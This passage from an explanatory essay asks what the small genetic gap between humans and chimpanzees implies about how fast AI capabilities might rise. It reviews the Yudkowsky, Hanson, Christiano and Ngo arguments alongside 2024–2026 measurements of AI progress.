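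No such number exists in DNA, but real mutations can have similarly outsized effects. For example, one changed letter in the duplicated gene ARHGAP11B gave its protein a new effect on stem cells. Worden imagines a single gene that had switched off eye development in moles but left the other instructions intact. A descendant could then regain complete eyes within a few generations. He treats this as a temporary exception to his speed limit, because evolution would be recovering an old design.

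The exception matters for human evolution because a mutation could also cause an existing design to be used in a new place or for longer. So a few genetic changes don't imply a small change in ability. A few kilobytes could extend, repeat or reconnect what an ape brain already has, but are unlikely to specify a complicated new organ from scratch. Consistent with this, the adult brain atlases show nearly the same cell types in humans and other apes.

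The genome also isn't the only source of information in an adult brain. Smith estimates that a person's memory can hold between 10 billion and 10 trillion bits, more than the entire genome. A small genetic change that made children better at learning from other people could therefore add far more information to the brain over a lifetime than the change itself contained.

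## What the count of changes has been taken to show about AI takeoff, 2008 to 2026

A small genetic change can have a large effect on a brain, and since 2008 writers on AI have argued over what this implies. If a few changes turned an ape's mind into a human one, a few discoveries might turn limited AI systems into enormously capable ones. People in this debate call such discoveries a "secret sauce", and a sudden takeoff would be more likely if they exist.

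In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of takeoff on Hanson's blog. Yudkowsky argued that human intelligence would have astonished anyone who knew only the earlier history of life, and that AI might be just as surprising. Hanson replied that early humans kept their lead because their useful mutations couldn't spread to chimpanzees, whereas people readily copy one another's inventions.

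### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gave the evolutionary argument in detail. It runs roughly like this:

1. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with the same main parts.
2. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. If one mutation is useful only once another is common, the two have to spread one after the other, so evolution had no time to build much complicated new machinery.
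3. Humans can nevertheless do far more than chimpanzees.
4. Fairly modest changes in design therefore produced large gains in ability.
5. Engineers can plan ahead, which natural selection can't, so they should find such gains at least as easily.

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between human and chimpanzee cognition lies in better algorithms, the procedures a brain uses to process information. He argues that if enlarging an ape's brain were enough, humans would have evolved much sooner, because organs can change size quickly under strong selection. He does not claim that a single mutation made the difference.

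He also thinks the better algorithms made larger brains worthwhile. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient brain would have shrunk and done the same work with less energy, but human brains grew.

The argument for a sudden takeoff also needs the premise that improvements in AI lead to further improvements. Natural selection did not get better at designing brains as brains improved, but an AI that does AI research could get better at designing AI. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the growth of the reaction depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If the average is below one, the reaction dies out. In the first reactor, in 1942, the average was only 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes.

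At most, the comparison with chimpanzees suggests that improvements to a mind had not become much harder to find by the time humans evolved. It doesn't show that AI has this kind of feedback.

### Do the premises hold?

The adult brain atlases support the first premise, since humans and other great apes have nearly the same types of cell in nearly the same proportions. But they don't show that human algorithms are better. Yudkowsky's own reasoning about energy suggests another explanation for the brain's slow growth, which is that the rewards of thinking may have risen slowly. Anything that made thinking more rewarding, such as better food, new tools or bigger social groups, would have favoured a larger brain.

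The second premise limits evolution less than it seems to. The human line had time for some 270 mutations with a 3 percent advantage to spread one after another, or about 90 with a 1 percent advantage. Waiting for the right mutations would lower these numbers, but overlap would raise them, since a second mutation can start to spread before the first has reached everyone. Evolution could therefore have built a brain organ with dozens of parts that each depend on the one before, but not one with thousands. Mutations that don't depend on one another can also spread at the same time, so the premise limits how complicated the new machinery can be much more than the number of mutations.

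Yudkowsky himself weakens the step from the third premise to the fourth. He thinks selection on the brain probably became much stronger in the human line, because competition between humans depended more on intelligence. In that case, the amount of selection could explain the large gap, even if the gains from each change were not unusually large. He claims only that the gains did not shrink much over time. Mutations with very small advantages rarely spread, and if each improvement had been much harder than the last, other species should have come close to catching up.

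Neanderthals came close to modern humans, at least in brain size. They inherited much of what they had from an ancestor they shared with us, so they didn't catch up from far behind, but they show that humans had a near competitor until fairly recently.

Even if a single change separated human from chimpanzee cognition, that wouldn't prove the step was easy. If human intelligence needed an extraordinarily unlikely mutation, nearly every planet would lack it and so have no observers. The few observers who did exist might look back at a single change and wrongly conclude that such changes are easy to find.

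Yudkowsky thinks the timing makes this unlikely. If intelligent life requires several steps that each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, on the rare planets where they all happen, they should be spread fairly evenly over the planet's history. With a handful of such steps, the gaps on Earth would be hundreds of millions of years. Yudkowsky thinks even the fifty million years since our ancestors were about as intelligent as mice is too short for such a step to be likely. This counts against an extremely improbable mutation, but not against one that was merely lucky.

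### Did evolution start late?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano accepts that human abilities rose abruptly, but doubts that this tells us much about AI. The argument in Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, can also be laid out in steps:

1. Evolution favours whatever leaves more offspring. For most of primate history, that gave little reward for inventing technology or passing on knowledge.
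2. Chimpanzees are bad at these things mainly because selection had hardly worked on them.
3. When selection turned to them in the human line, they improved quickly.
4. AI developers select for useful abilities from the beginning.
5. AI should therefore become useful gradually, without a jump like the one from apes to humans.

The gradual takeoff Christiano expects would still be fast. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. *What role should evolutionary analogies play* adds that tests of this kind are hard to apply, because a departure from the trend may be random noise.

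Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that it doesn't matter what evolution was selecting for. He argued that because humans exist, a small addition to a chimpanzee-like design can make it far more general, and AI researchers could come across a similar addition. This is a fair argument that a jump is possible, but it doesn't show that researchers would find the addition before less general systems had transformed the economy.

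Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, tests Christiano's argument by asking whether any simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture. Ngo counts changes as simple if moderately strong selection could produce them in about 100,000 years. If such changes exist, evolution failed to make an improvement that was easily available, and developers who want useful AI would probably make the equivalent improvement early. If they don't, culture may become worthwhile only after other abilities are in place, and AI could cross a similar threshold even if developers select carefully for usefulness.

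Ngo gave a yes about a 50 percent chance and considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture.

| Why other animals have so little culture | Ngo's probability that this is the main reason |
|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful until other abilities are good enough | 40% |
| It would be useful, but evolution has trouble selecting for it | 45% |
| It requires complicated new mental abilities | 15% |

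The second explanation fits Christiano's argument best. Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first animal to have a little of it gains almost nothing. The first explanation follows from simple arithmetic. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the first failure comes on average after

1 / (1 − *p*) attempts

A skill copied with 90 percent accuracy lasts 10 attempts on average, and one copied with 95 percent accuracy lasts 20, so a small improvement in copying can double how long a skill survives. The toddlers' social learning score of 0.86 would give about seven attempts, and the chimpanzees' score of 0.10 would give just over one. These scores come from three unfamiliar problems and are not real copying rates, but they illustrate how culture could become valuable quite suddenly.

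Some readers of Ngo's post drew the opposite conclusion from a yes answer. They reasoned that if simple changes to a chimpanzee have such large effects, AI may be one simple change away from a leap. Finding that only a few mutations separate human from chimpanzee cognition would therefore not decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because it could mean either that evolution had not selected for something easy to improve or that minds in general can improve in large jumps.

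Ngo also doubted that researchers would reliably pursue every simple, powerful idea, and put the chance that they would at 30 percent. AI researchers had neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early type in their book *Perceptrons*. An idea discovered late could also have a larger effect, because researchers would have more computing power to use with it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) supports this concern, reporting that some improvements to language models bring most of their benefit at large scale and may look modest in small tests.

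### A gain that happens once

Others in the debate accept the cultural intelligence hypothesis, which holds that humans evolved particular skills for learning from others. They credit most of the human advance to the knowledge that then accumulated. Language models already learn from a large part of what humans have written, so they can't repeat the change from almost no culture to a great deal of it. The comparison with chimpanzees would therefore be weak evidence for a sudden takeoff.

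Yudkowsky considered this objection in 2013 but left the question open. He noted that people pass on skills slowly and with many errors, while AI systems could copy theirs exactly, so humans may have achieved only a small part of the possible gain. But he also suggested that going from no transmission of knowledge to 1 percent might matter more than going from 1 percent to 99 percent.

Recent work shows that much of the progress in language models comes from their training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of the publicly known designs and public data collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 12, and better designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their models were small, so the test would understate the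 importance of designs that help mainly at large scale. Still, the result suggests that a learner can improve a great deal without a new design, much as human abilities grew after people invented writing.

### From mutations to designs

Even an exact count of mutations would be hard to turn into a forecast. A few DNA changes can cause many changes in how a brain computes. One mutation in a gene that regulates other genes could change the activity of hundreds of them, in several types of cell and at several ages. An engineer might have to rewrite many parts of a computer system to get the same result. So a short list of mutations is no evidence that a few discoveries would be enough for AI.

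Many mutations can adjust the same quantity. For example, a hundred mutations could each slightly increase the number of neurons and together double it. An AI developer can double the size of a network by changing a few numbers, although the larger network costs more to train. If human intelligence came mainly from such a doubling, the count of genetic changes would be high, but the equivalent change in AI would be very simple.

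Evolution also accumulates changes differently from engineers. A mutation usually has to be useful soon after it arises, or spread by luck. A research team can save an idea that is useless by itself until the other parts are ready, then put a hundred improvements into one model. Users would see a jump even though no single improvement was large.

With these problems in mind, the table sets out what each biological answer would suggest if AI progress did resemble human evolution.

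| Source of the human advance | Closest equivalent in AI | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|
| One change | One discovery that makes systems broadly capable | Little general ability before it and a great deal soon after |
| Several large changes | A handful of new methods | A few breaks in the trend, with steadier progress between them |
| Thousands of small changes | Many small improvements to data, designs and training | A smooth trend, unless many improvements arrive together |

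### AI progress to late 2026

AI has not followed the first row so far. Systems became broadly useful over several years, and their abilities have grown fast and at an accelerating rate, but not in a single leap. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a system can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length at first doubled about every seven months, but about every three and a half months for models released in 2024 and 2025.

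The best candidate for a large single change is the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Developers train these models to work through a problem before answering, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress was faster from about that time, but not on every measure. The trend stayed straight on WeirdML, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI also notes that developers made several changes within the same few months, including letting models use more computing power when they answer.

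In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist broke the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. One explanation nostalgebraist suggests is that the same improvement in training reached Anthropic later. If so, this fits Hanson's 2008 point that good ideas spread between AI developers, whereas useful mutations could not spread from humans to chimpanzees. It would also suggest that one important change can speed up progress without producing a sudden leap.

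The most striking break so far appeared in November 2026. Language models first learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in large amounts of text. This stage is called pretraining, and pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts. If *q* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, the loss is the average of

−ln(*q*)

OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on computer code they had not seen in training. METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitted two connected straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability a model gives to the correct token rises by about 2 percent a year at the first rate and by about 17 percent a year at the second.

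In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation for this break than the discovery of a secret sauce. gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and, once it solved the problem, could apply two years of ordinary research and a backlog of computing power almost at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, and thirteen models is a small sample for fitting two lines. If the explanation is right, though, many modest improvements produced the sharpest break in the record, which is why the last row of the table has an exception.

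Other measures don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, says that ECI and MCI, two indices of what models can do, have stayed on trend. In December, METR offered a hypothesis for the difference, that models may vary in how well they use long answers. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes most of the difference to reinforcement learning.

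Whether a mind seems to have improved suddenly depends on what is measured, and AI progress can look sudden on one measure and steady on another during the same months. Over human evolution, the number of neurons in the cortex roughly doubled, while humans gained the ability to land on the Moon, which they have done six times.

AI's record offers some support for Yudkowsky's view that better methods matter more than bigger machines. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish revealed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including its most capable ones, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But it is still unclear whether improvements in AI now lead to further improvements fast enough for a sudden takeoff. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of advances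 in training methods, with AI contributing to them, could come as early as 2027. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes one way this process could slow down. If better algorithms help only at larger scales, an AI could design them and still have to wait for enough computing power to train a model with them.

These measurements are more useful for forecasting AI than the comparison with chimpanzees, but they aren't evidence of how many mutations shaped the human brain. The loss of OpenAI's models fell because of their data, training methods and computing power, and it would have fallen just as fast whether human cognition came from one mutation or ten thousand. Even a perfectly smooth history of AI would not show that human abilities grew smoothly, because language models learned from existing human writing and never went through the stage at which a species with almost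 nothing to copy began to accumulate knowledge.
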